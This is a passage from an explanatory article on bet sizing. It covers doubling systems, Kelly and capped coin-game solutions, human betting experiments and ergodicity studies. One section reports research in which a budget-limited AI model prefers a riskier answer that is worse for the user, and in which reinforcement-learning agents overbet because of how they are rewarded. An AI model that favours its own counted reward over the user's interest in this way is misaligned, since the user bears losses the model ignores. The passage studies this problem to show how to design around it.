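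Doubling also prevents winnings from compounding. The player earns $1 per cycle whether the bankroll is $25 or $200, while a Kelly player with $200 would stake $40 a flip. The only benefit of a growing bankroll is that it occasionally becomes large enough to cover one more consecutive loss.

Raising stakes more slowly doesn't solve the problem. In the Labouchere system, a player writes down a list of numbers and stakes the sum of the first and last. After a win the player crosses out both numbers, and after a loss adds the lost stake to the end of the list. Rabung and Hyland compared two series of ten bets using this system, each with five wins, five losses and a final profit of 15 units. The player needed a starting bankroll of only 6 units in one series but at least 57 in the other, because the losses came in a worse order.

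Pflaumer simulated 100,000 Labouchere rounds at roulette with unlimited money and a target profit of one unit per round. Half the rounds finished within three bets. The longest took 145 bets, and the player would have needed a reserve of 271,792 units to win its one-unit profit.

Wang and Pleimling (2019), in *Online Gambling of Pure Chance*, simulated gamblers who multiplied their stakes by a constant after each loss, up to a maximum, and went back to the minimum after a win. At first, the spread of their results grew almost exponentially with the number of bets. Larger multipliers made huge losses and huge wins more likely.

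### Telling doubling from flat and Kelly betting

Kelly, flat and doubling players who each have $25 may all start by betting $5 on heads, but their next bets will differ after a loss.

| | Kelly player | Flat player | Doubling player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next stake | $4 | $5 | $10 |
| Share of the remaining $20 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Stake after that, if the next bet wins | $4.80 | $5 | $5 |

The three players differ in how their dollar stakes change after a loss. A Kelly bettor stakes less, but so does anyone who bets a constant fraction of their bankroll, whether that fraction is 10% or 40%.

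The betting fraction alone can be misleading. If the flat player keeps losing, the fraction rises from 20% to 25%, 33%, 50% and finally 100%, although the stake stays at $5. These fractions might suggest that the player is chasing losses. The player is taking more risk as the bankroll shrinks, which can end in ruin, but the cause is a failure to reduce the stake. A player who doubles from $1, by contrast, looks cautious at first, with a fraction of only 8% after one loss compared with the Kelly player's 20%.

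An observer therefore needs to know both the stake and the bankroll. Meng and Fu could identify players who doubled after losses because those players' stakes kept returning to the same amount. They couldn't look for players who bet a constant fraction of their bankroll, because they didn't know how much money each player had at each bet.

Stakes after wins help confirm the pattern. After a first win, the Kelly player raises the stake to $6, while the flat and doubling players stay at $5. After a loss and then a win, the doubling player drops from $10 back to $5, even though the bankroll has just risen from $20 to $30. A player who had raised the stake because of a lasting change, such as a new willingness to take risks, would have no reason to cut it then.

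The doubling player can stake different amounts with the same bankroll. The player starts with $25 and stakes $5, but after a win and then a loss, the player has $25 again and stakes $10. The Kelly and flat players would stake the same amount both times, because neither considers the result of the last flip.

One large bet after a loss doesn't prove that a player is doubling, because betting more can make sense near the end of a game. For example, *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game* calculates that a player with $25, three flips left and a $250 cap gets the highest expected payout by staking everything. The best bet is the same whether the previous flip was heads or tails.

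## How the goal, a payout cap and a deadline change the best stake

The best stake depends on the player's goal, even when the coin and bankroll stay the same. Suppose a player has $25, three flips of the 60/40 coin and no cap on winnings.

| Goal | First stake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected bankroll | $25.00 | Mean of $43.20, with a 78% chance of ruin |
| Best chance of reaching $50 | $12.50 | 64.8% chance of success |
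| Highest median from one constant fraction | $8.33 | Median of $29.63 |
| Highest log growth rate | $5.00 | Median of $28.80 |

The $8.33 stake, a third of the bankroll, follows from a worked example in *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events*. The median game of three flips has two heads and one tail, so the player should bet the Kelly stake for a coin that lands heads two times in three. The player who wants $50 adjusts the stake after each flip and succeeds whenever at least two of the three are heads.

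Without a cap, the stake in the first row stays at 100% of the bankroll however many flips remain.

### The exact solution of the capped game

Haghani and Dewey's game had a $250 cap and time for about 300 bets. Gwern Branwen, in *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game*, worked out the highest expected payout for a player who knows both limits. Let *V*<sub>*n*</sub>(*w*) be that payout for a player with a bankroll of *w* dollars and *n* bets left. The player gains nothing by staking more than it takes to reach $250, so the stake on heads, *x*, is at most *w* and at most 250 − *w*. The best stake then gives

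*V*<sub>*n*</sub>(*w*) = max<sub>*x*</sub> [0.6 *V*<sub>*n*−1</sub>(*w* + *x*) + 0.4 *V*<sub>*n*−1</sub>(*w* − *x*)]

With no bets left, the payout is the bankroll, so *V*<sub>0</sub>(*w*) = *w*. Branwen solved the equation by backward induction. He used the values with no bets left to find the best stake and value for every bankroll with one bet left, then used those values to do the same with two bets left, and so on back to the first flip.

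With one bet left and $25, staking everything has an expected payout of $30, while staking 20% has an expected payout of $26. A player who goes broke on the last bet misses no later bets. With four bets left, the cap begins to matter, because four all-in wins would turn $25 into $400 and the player could keep only $250 of it.

For the full 300 bets, the optimal expected payout is $246.61. Haghani and Dewey estimated just under $240 for a modified Kelly rule, in which the player stakes a constant 10% to 20% of the bankroll and stops at the cap. Branwen's simulation of the 20% version averaged about $236.

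The next table gives the best first stakes from a bankroll of $25. The second column shows the whole-dollar stakes Branwen's program chose, which he listed for up to 150 bets. The third shows every stake that ties for best if the player can bet fractions of a cent.

| Bets left | Stake chosen by the program | All equally good stakes | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | $25 | $30.00 |
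| 3 | $25 | $25 | $43.20 |
| 4 | $10 | $6.25 to $25 | $45.36 |
| 10 | $14 | $2.54 to $20.12 | $62.60 |
| 50 | $6 | $5.95 to $6.61 | $139.36 |
| 100 | $4 | $3.45 to $5.12 | $192.10 |
| 300 | Not listed | About $0.40 to $4.40 | $246.61 |

The ties arise because the graph of *V* against the bankroll consists of straight segments, as Arthur Breitman, who gave Branwen a formula for the graph, pointed out. On each segment, an extra dollar is worth 1.5 times as much as on the next segment up. If a win would put the player on one segment and a loss on the segment below, raising the stake by a dollar adds 0.6 × 1 to the expected value and subtracts 0.4 × 1.5, so the expected value stays the same.

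The Kelly stake of 20% is the wrong benchmark for the capped game. With three bets left, the $5 Kelly stake is far too little. With 100 bets left, it is one of the best stakes. With 300 left, it is slightly too much, but betting $5 once and then betting optimally would reduce the expected payout by only about three cents.

The 20% rule does much worse near the cap. A player with $240 who stakes $48 can gain only $10, so the bet has an expected loss of $13.20. With a balance above about $221, every 20% stake has an expected loss. In Branwen's simulations, the best constant fraction to stake over 300 bets was about 12%. The 20% rule fell furthest short of optimal play in a game of 23 bets, where it averaged $58.70 and optimal play averaged $94.80.

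At even money, a player can arrange the stakes to finish with $250 after one chosen sequence of flips and with nothing after any other. This costs the same for every sequence, because a correct bet doubles the stake whether it is on heads or tails. A starting bankroll of $25 is a tenth of $250, so it can cover a tenth of all possible sequences. The optimal player covers those with the most heads. Over 300 flips, these are all the sequences with at least 162 heads and some with 161, which is enough to reach $250 in about 98.6% of games.

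In nearly all the remaining games, the player finishes with nothing. The optimal player accepts this because the goal is to maximize the expected payout, and a player who has fallen far behind gives up little by betting everything near the end. Perfect play can therefore leave the player broke, but only on the last few flips.

Haghani and Dewey's players couldn't have followed this solution exactly, because they learned of the cap only when they approached it. Not knowing the coin's bias would have mattered less. Branwen also considered a player who starts with a rough guess that heads comes up 70% of the time and revises it after each flip. Over 300 bets, this player's expected payout is only about $1 lower than if they had known the true probability.

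### Targets, deadlines and bold play

Some players need a particular sum and have no use for anything less. Under bold play, such a player stakes just enough to reach the target with one win, or the whole bankroll if even that would fall short. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that when every even-money bet favours the house, no strategy has a better chance of reaching a target than bold play. The table gives the chance of turning $25 into $50.

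| Game | One $25 bet | $1 bets, no deadline | $1 bets, at most 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-money bet in European roulette | 48.6% | 20.6% | 7% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Heads on the 60/40 coin | 60% | Over 99.99% | 99% |

In roulette, small bets are worse because the player stakes far more money at a disadvantage before finishing. With a fair coin and no deadline, bet size makes no difference because, as Kuszmaul shows, all strategies that end at either the target or zero succeed equally often. A deadline favours large bets, since a player making $1 bets will usually run out of time. With the 60/40 coin, small bets are better for this target because the player's advantage adds up over many bets.

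Even a bettor with an edge may need very large stakes when the target is distant and the deadline is close. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (Taga, Oymak and Shekhar, 2026) studies this problem in statistical testing, where a researcher treats data as a series of bets against a hypothesis and rejects the hypothesis if an imaginary bankroll grows large enough before the data run out.

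In one of their examples, a player bets on 20 flips of the 60/40 coin and aims for 20 times the starting bankroll. A player who stakes 20% on each flip succeeds about 0.09% of the time, because only an almost unbroken run of heads is enough. A player who stakes 75% succeeds about 13% of the time. The best strategy, which changes the stake as the game goes on, succeeds about 22% of the time. The 22% figure follows from the same reasoning as in the capped game, because the starting bankroll can cover a twentieth of all 20-flip sequences.

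Taga and colleagues also calculated when a bettor should choose half Kelly, full Kelly or an all-in bet. The choice depends on how the average log growth per bet that the bettor still needs compares with the rate Kelly betting provides. In their easier test cases, a bettor who is roughly on schedule should bet the Kelly fraction, one who is ahead should bet less, and one who is behind should go all-in. When the edge was very small, half Kelly was never the best choice, and going all-in was best in more situations.

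Betting less when ahead can also raise the chance of reaching the target. In an example with a 99% chance of winning each bet and five bets left, cutting the stake to three-quarters of the Kelly stake raised that chance from 97.0% to 99.9%.

The capped coin game fits this pattern. To turn $25 into $250 in 300 flips, a player needs an average log growth of 0.0077 per flip, well below the 0.0201 that Kelly betting provides. The player starts ahead of schedule, so it makes sense that 12% stakes do better than 20% stakes. With only 23 flips, the player needs 0.100 per flip, well above the Kelly rate, and starts far behind schedule.

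Borrowing changes the best way to reach a target. In Kuszmaul's model, a player making fair bets can choose the odds and risk up to *L* times the current bankroll. The best chance of multiplying the bankroll by *r* is then about *r*<sup>−1/*L*</sup>. A player who can risk ten times the bankroll could turn $25 into $250 about 79% of the time, compared with 10% without borrowing.

One large bet at tenfold leverage would succeed only 53% of the time. A long series of small, likely gains does better, because each win increases how much the player can borrow for the next bet. When a rare loss occurs, the lender bears most of it.

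### Agents trained to maximise expected reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, or agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward. The usual goal is to maximise expected total reward. If the reward is profit from betting, with no cap, the agent does this by staking everything whenever the edge is positive.

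In the coin flip from Peters and Gell-Mann, heads adds 50% to a player's wealth and tails removes 40%. If the player starts with 100, the average after two flips is 110.25, but the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36, so three of the four are losses.

After 1,000 flips, a player needs at least 558 heads to be ahead, which happens in about one game in 7,000. The winnings in those few games are large enough to keep the average growing.

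In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) let an agent choose what fraction of its wealth to expose to this coin. Exposing everything maximises expected wealth, while exposing 25% maximises log growth. They trained the agent for 100,000 games with a widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimization, and rewarded it with the change in its wealth. They ran 100 test games of 1,000 flips, each starting from a wealth of 100.

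| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |

The first agent overbet heavily, though it didn't learn to expose everything. Exposing a constant fraction of about 69% would give a similar median. The agent's mean was also lower than the other agent's in these 100 games, which seems odd because it was trained to maximise the mean. When Baumann and colleagues ran it a million times, its mean rose to about 48,010, above the other agent's 15,883. The extra games included some of the rare, enormous wins that had also shaped its training.

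So the first agent was fairly good at the goal its designers had set, but that goal was a poor one for an owner who would run the agent once and wanted a good typical result. Samuelson's objection also applies here, since an owner who valued every unit of wealth equally would have no reason to prefer the second agent.

The logarithm didn't produce perfect betting either. Betting a constant 25% would give a median of almost 50,000, about nine times what the second agent achieved. In some training runs with the logarithm, agents got stuck betting nothing, which kept them safe from ruin but meant giving up a favourable bet.

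*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, a later review by Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), describes a delivery robot that must choose between two routes. The fast route earns more per trip, about 89 points on average compared with 80, but each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The review uses the example to warn against relying on short-term averages. The robot's problem is milder than the coin game because always taking the safe route gives a higher expected total after 23 trips, so training the robot to maximise expected reward over a long enough period would help. In the coin game, playing longer only makes the expected value a worse guide to the typical result.

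The review covers three remedies:

- The training algorithm can replace the reward with a transformed one. For the coin, the right transformation is the logarithm. For less familiar problems, the 2023 paper estimates a transformation from a record of past rewards.
- The designer can add long-run growth to the goal. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, use a weighted sum of expected reward and an estimate of growth based on the geometric mean, which multiplies results together instead of adding them.
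- The agent can face the same choice many times within one training game, so that it learns from the compounded result.

All three methods improved results in the coin game, but each has limits. The first needs a record of rewards before it can find a transformation. Sheng and Baumann's method works only with a fixed list of possible actions, and the designer has to choose the weight on growth. The third requires the agent to learn how its situation changes over time, which is hard in a complex environment. Baumann and colleagues note that researchers have tried these methods only on fairly simple problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart or landing a simulated spacecraft.

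An agent can also go broke because its training fails. Branwen tried two reinforcement-learning algorithms on the capped 60/40 game, with a reward only at the end. One kept betting its entire bankroll or more, so it always went broke before receiving a reward. The other drifted towards betting everything or nothing. After Branwen restricted its possible bets and adjusted its settings, it earned the equivalent of about $240 a game, close to the optimum. The agents made early all-in bets because they had failed to learn the game. The optimal player with 300 flips left stakes less than a fifth of the bankroll.

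### Limited liability near ruin

An agent can also take excessive risks because someone else pays for its largest losses. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses agents that stop when their budget reaches zero. Such an agent has limited liability. If it has $10 left and causes a $100 loss, its calculation includes only the first $10.

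In one of their examples, an AI assistant tries to keep a user satisfied and has 10 points of goodwill left. The conversation ends if the goodwill runs out.

| Type of answer | Possible results | Expected change for the user | Expected change counted by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | +7 | +8 |
| Extremely detailed | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | +4.5 | +9 |

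With one answer left, the agent prefers the extremely detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the user. A harsher penalty wouldn't change this, because the agent counts the worst result as −10 whether it is −100 or −1,000. The designer could instead raise the reward for an action that cannot lead to the bad result, if one exists.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that the effect depends on both the budget and the time left. An agent with a small budget and little time left can become risk-seeking because it has few future rewards to lose. With a small budget and a long future, it tends to become cautious, because it would lose many later rewards if it ran out. With a large enough budget, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward. An agent designed to plan only a few steps ahead may therefore be more reckless when its budget is low.

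The 60/40 coin game doesn't have this problem, because a player cannot stake more than the bankroll and every dollar lost is the player's own. The all-in bet with three flips left comes from the coin's edge and the approaching end of the game.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave language models a choice between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The player starts with $1 and stops when the money runs out, so losing on gold in the first round costs only $1. With three rounds, starting with gold gives an expected final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for silver, but with ten rounds it is better to start with silver.

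Three models that reason before answering (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold for the three-round game and silver for the ten-round game. When prompted to answer quickly, all three chose silver for the three-round game too. Two models that do not reason before answering chose silver in both games.

The researchers presented this as a qualitative check on a few models, without statistical tests. The prompt also told the models to maximise expected returns, so choosing gold may show only that they followed the instruction and did the arithmetic correctly.

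## Experiments in which people bet on a biased coin

A player can do well in the capped coin game without knowing the exact solution. Haghani and Dewey simulated players who bet a constant fraction of their bankroll on heads and stopped at the $250 cap. When the fraction was 10%, 15% or 20%, about 95% of the simulated players reached the cap within 300 flips. When it was 5% or 40%, about 70% did. Only 21% of the 61 real players reached the cap.

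The 49 men and 12 women played in groups of 2 to 15, in conference rooms and classrooms. A supervisor told them not to talk or use the internet. Anyone who accepted the $25 had to stay for the full thirty minutes, even after going broke or reaching the cap, so nobody could leave earlier by betting more.

| Result | Share of players | Number of players | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the cap (finished with $200 or more) | 21% | 13 | About $250 |
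| Finished in between | 51% | 31 | $75 |
| Went bust (finished with less than $2) | 28% | 17 | Almost nothing |

The average payout was $91. The total was $5,574, according to *Lessons from Betting on a Biased Coin* (2016), a web version of the study published by Elm Wealth, the investment firm Haghani founded. A third of the players finished with less than their original $25. Since 28% went bust, only about three people can have lost money without losing nearly all of it.

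Bad luck doesn't explain these results, because 59.6% of the 7,253 flips the players bet on landed heads. But players averaged only 119 flips each, compared with 300 in the simulations. Some stopped early because they had gone broke or reached the cap, and others must have bet slowly. Over 119 flips, a player who always staked 20% would reach $250 roughly 65% of the time, and one who always staked 10% would do so roughly 40% of the time. Slow play could explain part of the gap between 21% and 95%. It can't explain why players went broke, because a player staking 20% would have only about a 1% chance of finishing 119 flips with less than $2.

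### Erratic stakes

The players' average stake was 15% of the bankroll, which is below the Kelly fraction and quite sensible in a game with a cap. Some players bet more than the Kelly fraction, though Viswanathan describes many as doing so in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (2016). Haghani and Dewey faulted the players for swinging between small and large bets.

A player whose stakes average 15% of the bankroll can still have a losing strategy. Suppose a player repeatedly stakes 5% on four flips and 55% on the fifth. The typical bankroll shrinks by about 0.4% a flip, because the large bet loses more than the four small ones gain. With a constant stake of 15%, it would grow by 1.9% a flip.

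Eighteen of the 61 players staked everything on one flip, and some of them did it on tails. With one such bet each, about 7 of the 18 would have gone broke if all had chosen heads, and about 11 if all had chosen tails. Seventeen players went bust, so single all-in bets probably account for many of the failures but not all of them. The rest would have had to go all-in repeatedly or lose a series of large bets.

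The evidence for doubling after losses is weaker than the evidence for erratic betting. Haghani and Dewey concluded from betting patterns and interviews after the game that "quite a few participants" thought some form of Martingale betting was best. They gave no count, and they used "Martingale" for any increase in stakes after a loss, so we don't know how many players believed in doubling, how many doubled, or how many of those went bust.

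Betting on tails was much more common than betting everything. Forty-one players (67%) bet on tails at least once, and 29 (48%) did so more than five times. A few bets on tails might be made out of curiosity, and they cost little if the stakes are small, but regular betting on tails is harder to justify.

The 13 players who bet on tails more than a quarter of the time were more likely to do so just after a string of heads. This looks like the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails becomes "due" after a run of heads. Some players may have doubted that the coin favoured heads, since only 75% of those who answered a question about this afterwards said they believed it, but a string of heads should have made a doubter more confident in heads. Psychologists have also found that people who guess the flips of a biased coin often match their guesses to the odds. If the coin comes up heads 70% of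 the time, they guess heads about 70% of the time, although always guessing heads would win more.

Only five players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and it did not noticeably help two of them. One barely doubled the starting $25 and the other had only broken even after about 100 flips. Most players found betting a constant share of the bankroll surprisingly unintuitive. They also did not seem to discover it through practice, since Haghani and Dewey saw errors of similar size throughout the game. After talking the strategy over with the players, the two researchers felt that the players would do better a second time, but did not run the game again to test this.

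### What the coin game leaves unexplained

The percentages are imprecise because there were only 61 players. If they were a random sample of similar people, the true share who would go bust could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 40%. The players were finance students and young professionals, mostly men, so the results may not apply to people in general. Haghani and Dewey also round the main result up in the abstract, where they write that about 30% of players lost their full $25. In the paper itself, they report that 28% finished with less than $2.

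The hidden cap makes individual stakes hard to judge. Players knew that a maximum existed but not what it was, so a sensible stake depended on what each player guessed. Someone who expected a cap of $50 had good reason to bet cautiously, while someone who expected $10,000 had good reason to bet near the Kelly fraction. The cap also hides differences among the 13 most successful players, since a skilled player and a lucky one would both have collected about $250.

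The experiment also had no control group, since everyone had the same coin, instructions and kind of cap. Haghani and Dewey attributed the mistakes to several known biases, including the illusion of control and the gambler's fallacy, and to a lack of teaching about bet sizing. These are reasonable guesses, but testing them would have required a second group with something changed, such as a lesson on the Kelly criterion, a visible cap or a different coin.

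Viswanathan offered another explanation for large stakes, based on players' savings outside the game. On a single flip, the best betting fraction for a player with logarithmic utility is 0.2 × (1 + *w*/*g*), capped at 100%, where *w* is the outside wealth and *g* is the bankroll in the game. In a longer game, the best first stake is smaller. Viswanathan calculated that in a 25-flip game, it is about 66% of the bankroll for a player with outside wealth of $25,000, or 1,000 times the bankroll.

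This argument is much weaker for the game that Haghani and Dewey ran. With the same savings and 300 flips, Viswanathan's method gives a first stake of only about 25% without a cap, and a $250 cap lowers it further. For someone with $25,000 in savings, $250 is a small sum, so the best strategy is close to the one that maximises the expected payout, which starts with a stake of no more than about $4.40.

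Outside wealth doesn't justify doubling or erratic betting either. Viswanathan proved that for a wide class of utility functions, the best stake depends only on how many heads and tails have come up so far, not on their order. So even a rich player makes a mistake by betting more because the last flip was a loss.

### Coins with different edges

Haghani and Dewey used a single coin, so they couldn't see whether people bet more when the odds are better. The decision researcher Pavel Atanasov and three colleagues tested this with coins whose bias varied from round to round, and presented the results in a conference talk, *Edge & Endowment Insensitivity in Bet Sizing* (Atanasov, Dana and colleagues, 2019). The players saw each coin's probability of heads, chose an amount in cents and bet on heads or tails. One group of 103 people played without help, and another group of 109 also saw the Kelly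 stake before each bet. For example, with a balance of 23 cents and a 70% chance of heads, the recommended bet was 9 cents on heads.

At even money, the Kelly fraction equals the edge, so a Kelly player's betting fraction rises by one percentage point for every percentage point of edge. Atanasov and colleagues estimated how closely the two groups followed this rule over nearly 12,000 bets.

| | Rise in betting fraction per point of edge | Rise between a 55% coin and a 70% coin |
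|---|---|---|
| Kelly player | 1 | 30 points |
| Players shown the Kelly stake | 0.68 | About 20 points |
| Players without help | 0.24 | About 7 points |

After statistical adjustments, the estimates fell to 0.64 with advice and 0.15 without. The second estimate is less than two standard errors from zero, so players without advice may have hardly responded to the edge.

Risk aversion doesn't explain why players raised their bets so little on better coins. A cautious player would stake a smaller share on every coin but still stake far more on a 70% coin than on a 55% one. The players' bets on weak coins suggested moderate risk aversion, while their bets on strong coins suggested a much higher level. Misjudging probabilities could account for less than half of the effect. Players also underestimated how much more profitable the better coins were. A bet on a 60% coin is twice as profitable,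 on average, as the same bet on a 55% coin, and a bet on a 70% coin is four times as profitable. But 60% seems barely better than 55% to someone who looks only at the chance of winning.

Atanasov and colleagues found a second bias, which they call endowment insensitivity. Players adjusted their stakes too little when their bankroll changed, so they bet a smaller share of a large bankroll than of a small one. Always betting $5 is a stronger form of the same mistake.

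Advice reduced both biases but did not remove them. Players in the second group still departed from the correct stake, even though it was on the screen and they didn't have to know the Kelly formula or do any arithmetic. The average of 0.68 could mean that most people moved part of the way towards the advice, or that some followed it closely and others ignored it.

These results deserve some caution because they come from conference slides, and no published version seems to have followed. The slides contain little about who the players were or how the researchers recruited them, and the stakes on the example screen were cents. The comparison between the two groups is still useful because the original coin game lacked one like it.

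A later experiment by Haghani's firm, Elm Wealth, supports the same conclusion, although the players had to estimate their own edge. In *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024), 118 people with financial training each received $50 to trade stocks and bonds. For each of 15 days, they could see the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early, with the market prices blacked out. They knew from the start that they could keep at most $100.

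The players guessed the market's direction correctly on only 51.5% of about 2,000 trades, and 16% of them went bust. They didn't place larger trades when they were more likely to be right. On about 30% of the days they traded, their positions were more than 20 times their capital, so a 5% market move against them could wipe them out. With the same guesses but steady and more moderate positions, none would have gone bust and their average gain would have been 10% instead of 3%.

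Five veteran traders did far better. They skipped about a third of the opportunities, bet heavily on others and all made money. Elm Wealth credits this mostly to how they sized their trades, but the traders also guessed the direction correctly 63% of the time. With only five hand-picked traders, we can't tell how much of the difference came from skill at sizing. Another 1,500 or so people played online with no money at stake, and 36% of them went bust, though they were also a less selected group.

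### When gains and losses multiply

In their work on ergodicity economics, Peters and his collaborators predict that people who want their wealth to grow as fast as possible will be risk-neutral (*η* = 0) when bets add or subtract fixed sums, and will have logarithmic utility (*η* = 1) when bets multiply their wealth. The usual alternative is that each person has the same level of risk aversion in both situations.

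In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested these predictions on 18 people in Copenhagen. The participants lay in a brain scanner on two days and started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. They first watched a series of abstract images. On one day, each image added or subtracted a fixed amount of up to 428 kroner, and on the other, each multiplied their money by a fixed factor, from about a half to about two.

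After learning what the images did, the participants made 312 choices a day between pairs of gambles. Each gamble was a fair coin toss between two images, and the participants didn't see which image had won. At the end of each day, a computer picked ten of their chosen gambles at random and applied the results to their money.

All 18 participants were more risk-averse on the multiplicative day. The most likely value of *η* was 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day, and the average increase was almost exactly 1. The raw choices fit the theory less closely. In 25 of the 312 choices on each day, a risk-neutral person and a person with logarithmic utility would choose differently. In those choices, participants took the logarithmic option 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, as the theory predicts. They took it 49% of the time on the additive day, when the theory predicts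 they would mostly avoid it.

Critics pointed out that the two days differed in other ways. Participants couldn't see their wealth while choosing, so they may have guessed at it, and their guesses may have differed between the days. Meder and colleagues also discarded any sequence of images that would have taken a participant's money below zero or above 5,000 kroner. This removed mostly rising sequences on the multiplicative day and mostly falling ones on the additive day.

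The economist Jason Doctor and two colleagues objected that the analysis treated each choice as if it stood alone, while a person with a stable utility function would take the later rounds into account. Suppose someone has logarithmic utility for final wealth and expects to finish an additive session well ahead. Any one gamble is then small compared with the expected total, so this person doesn't need to be very cautious about it. In a multiplicative session, the same person should be equally cautious in every round. An observer who looked only at single choices would find a higher *η* in the multiplicative session, although the person's preferences had not changed.

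*The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) reports a second test, in which multiplicative bets made people more cautious only when they had to decide quickly. People with time to calculate may bring in other considerations or simply compare the average payoffs.

The largest test is Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, which Peters co-wrote. The researchers registered their analysis before collecting data. They kept the images and the two kinds of session but fixed several of the earlier problems. The 58 participants could see their wealth at all times, and every choice changed it immediately. The final amount determined their pay, which averaged about $75 and could reach about $730. Each person made 160 choices per session. The researchers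 excluded people with training in finance or mathematics, and dropped another eight who failed to learn what the images did.

The table gives the estimates from both Copenhagen studies. The last column shows the constant stake that a person with no outside wealth and an *η* equal to the multiplicative estimate would choose on the 60/40 coin.

| | *η* with additive bets | *η* with multiplicative bets | Equivalent stake on the 60/40 coin |
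|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for fastest growth | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| Meder and colleagues | 0.15 | 1.15 | 17% |
| Skjold and colleagues | 0.10 | 1.06 | 19% |

For the group that Skjold and colleagues studied, the 95% interval for the multiplicative estimate runs from 0.66 to 1.46, which corresponds to stakes of about 30% down to 14%. All 58 participants had a higher estimate in the multiplicative session. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model uses the whole group's results to refine each person's estimate, which pulls individuals towards the average. Participants who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other (a correlation of 0.44).

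There is therefore fairly good evidence, at least in this kind of task, that people become more careful when bets multiply their wealth, but weaker evidence that they do so because they are maximising growth. Skjold and colleagues compared the growth theory with a strict version of utility theory, in which a person's *η* for money in the game must be the same in both sessions. They did not test a version in which people have stable preferences and plan ahead, so their experiment improves on the earlier one but does not fully answer Doctor's objection.

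### Good choices between gambles and poor choices of stake

Skjold and colleagues consider the coin game loosely consistent with their theory because the average stake of 15% is fairly close to 20%. In their terms, a constant 15% stake corresponds to an *η* of about 1.34, which is within their interval. They also note that stakes varied a lot between players and from one bet to the next. Haghani and Dewey concluded from the same average and variation that people play badly.

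The disagreement is mostly about whether risk aversion or inconsistency matters. Skjold and colleagues estimated each person's risk aversion separately from the inconsistency of their choices, so someone could choose quite erratically and still have an estimated *η* near 1. In the coin game, inconsistency costs money directly, because one stake of 100% can end the game for a player whose other stakes were reasonable.

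The participants in Copenhagen also had an easier task, because they never chose a stake. They picked one of two gambles, and in the multiplicative session each gain or loss scaled automatically with their current wealth. Even the worst image left them with 43% of their money, so nobody could go broke on one choice. A player in the coin game has to do this scaling by typing a smaller amount after each loss and a larger one after each win. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who enter their own stakes adjust them too little.

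Atanasov's results conflict more seriously with the growth theory. A person who maximised growth would stake four times as much on a 70% coin as on a 55% coin, and the unaided players did not come close to this ratio. The Copenhagen researchers could not have found the same weakness, because every gamble they offered was a fair coin toss. Their participants had to judge the size of gains and losses but never had to decide how much to bet based on a probability.

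## How people change their stakes after losses and wins

Some players in the coin game told Haghani and Dewey that they favoured raising their bets after losses. Evidence from studies of other games is mixed on whether people usually do this.

The term "loss chasing" adds to the confusion because researchers also use it for behaviour that has nothing to do with stakes. In *An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling*, Auer and Griffiths (2022) built five measures of it from the accounts of online casino players, including how regularly players emptied their accounts and how often they deposited more money during a session. *Does Losing on a Previous Betting Day Predict How Long it Takes* points out that screening questions for gambling disorder are about whether a person returned another day to recover losses. A gambler could do all of these things while always betting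 the same amount, so only studies that record stakes or odds can show whether people follow anything like the Martingale rule.

### Laboratory experiments

*The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* summarises the results of experiments, published by Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson in 1990, in which people chose whether to gamble after a gain or a loss. People took more risk after a gain, apparently because they thought of recent winnings as the casino's money. Thaler and Johnson called this the house money effect. After a loss, people usually took less risk, except when a bet gave them a chance to win back what they had lost, which is known as the break-even effect.

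Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether people take more or less risk after losing, and Imas (2016) proposed an explanation in *The Realization Effect*. He distinguished realized losses, which a person has already paid, from paper losses, which are still part of an unfinished game. He found that people take less risk after realized losses and more after paper losses.

Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated his main experiment with 203 people. Each person received an envelope containing €8 and could bet up to €2 on each of four rolls of a die. A bet had a one in six chance of winning and paid seven times the stake. After the third roll, one group handed over their losses or collected their winnings. The other group only saw their total on a screen. The table shows how stakes changed between the third and fourth rolls among people who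 had lost all three.

| | Imas | Merkle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People who lost three times | About 50 | 115 |
| Change after paper losses | +23 cents | +4 cents |
| Change after realized losses | −15 cents | −12 cents |
| Difference | 38 cents | 16 cents |

In the replication, the 16-cent difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and people with paper losses barely raised their stakes. When Merkle and colleagues pooled both sets of data, the difference was 24 cents and statistically significant.

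Players in this game could break even without raising their stakes. Those with paper losses had staked an average of €2.67 over three rolls. A winning bet made a profit of six times the stake, so a winning bet of 45 cents would have recovered that amount, but they staked 82 cents.

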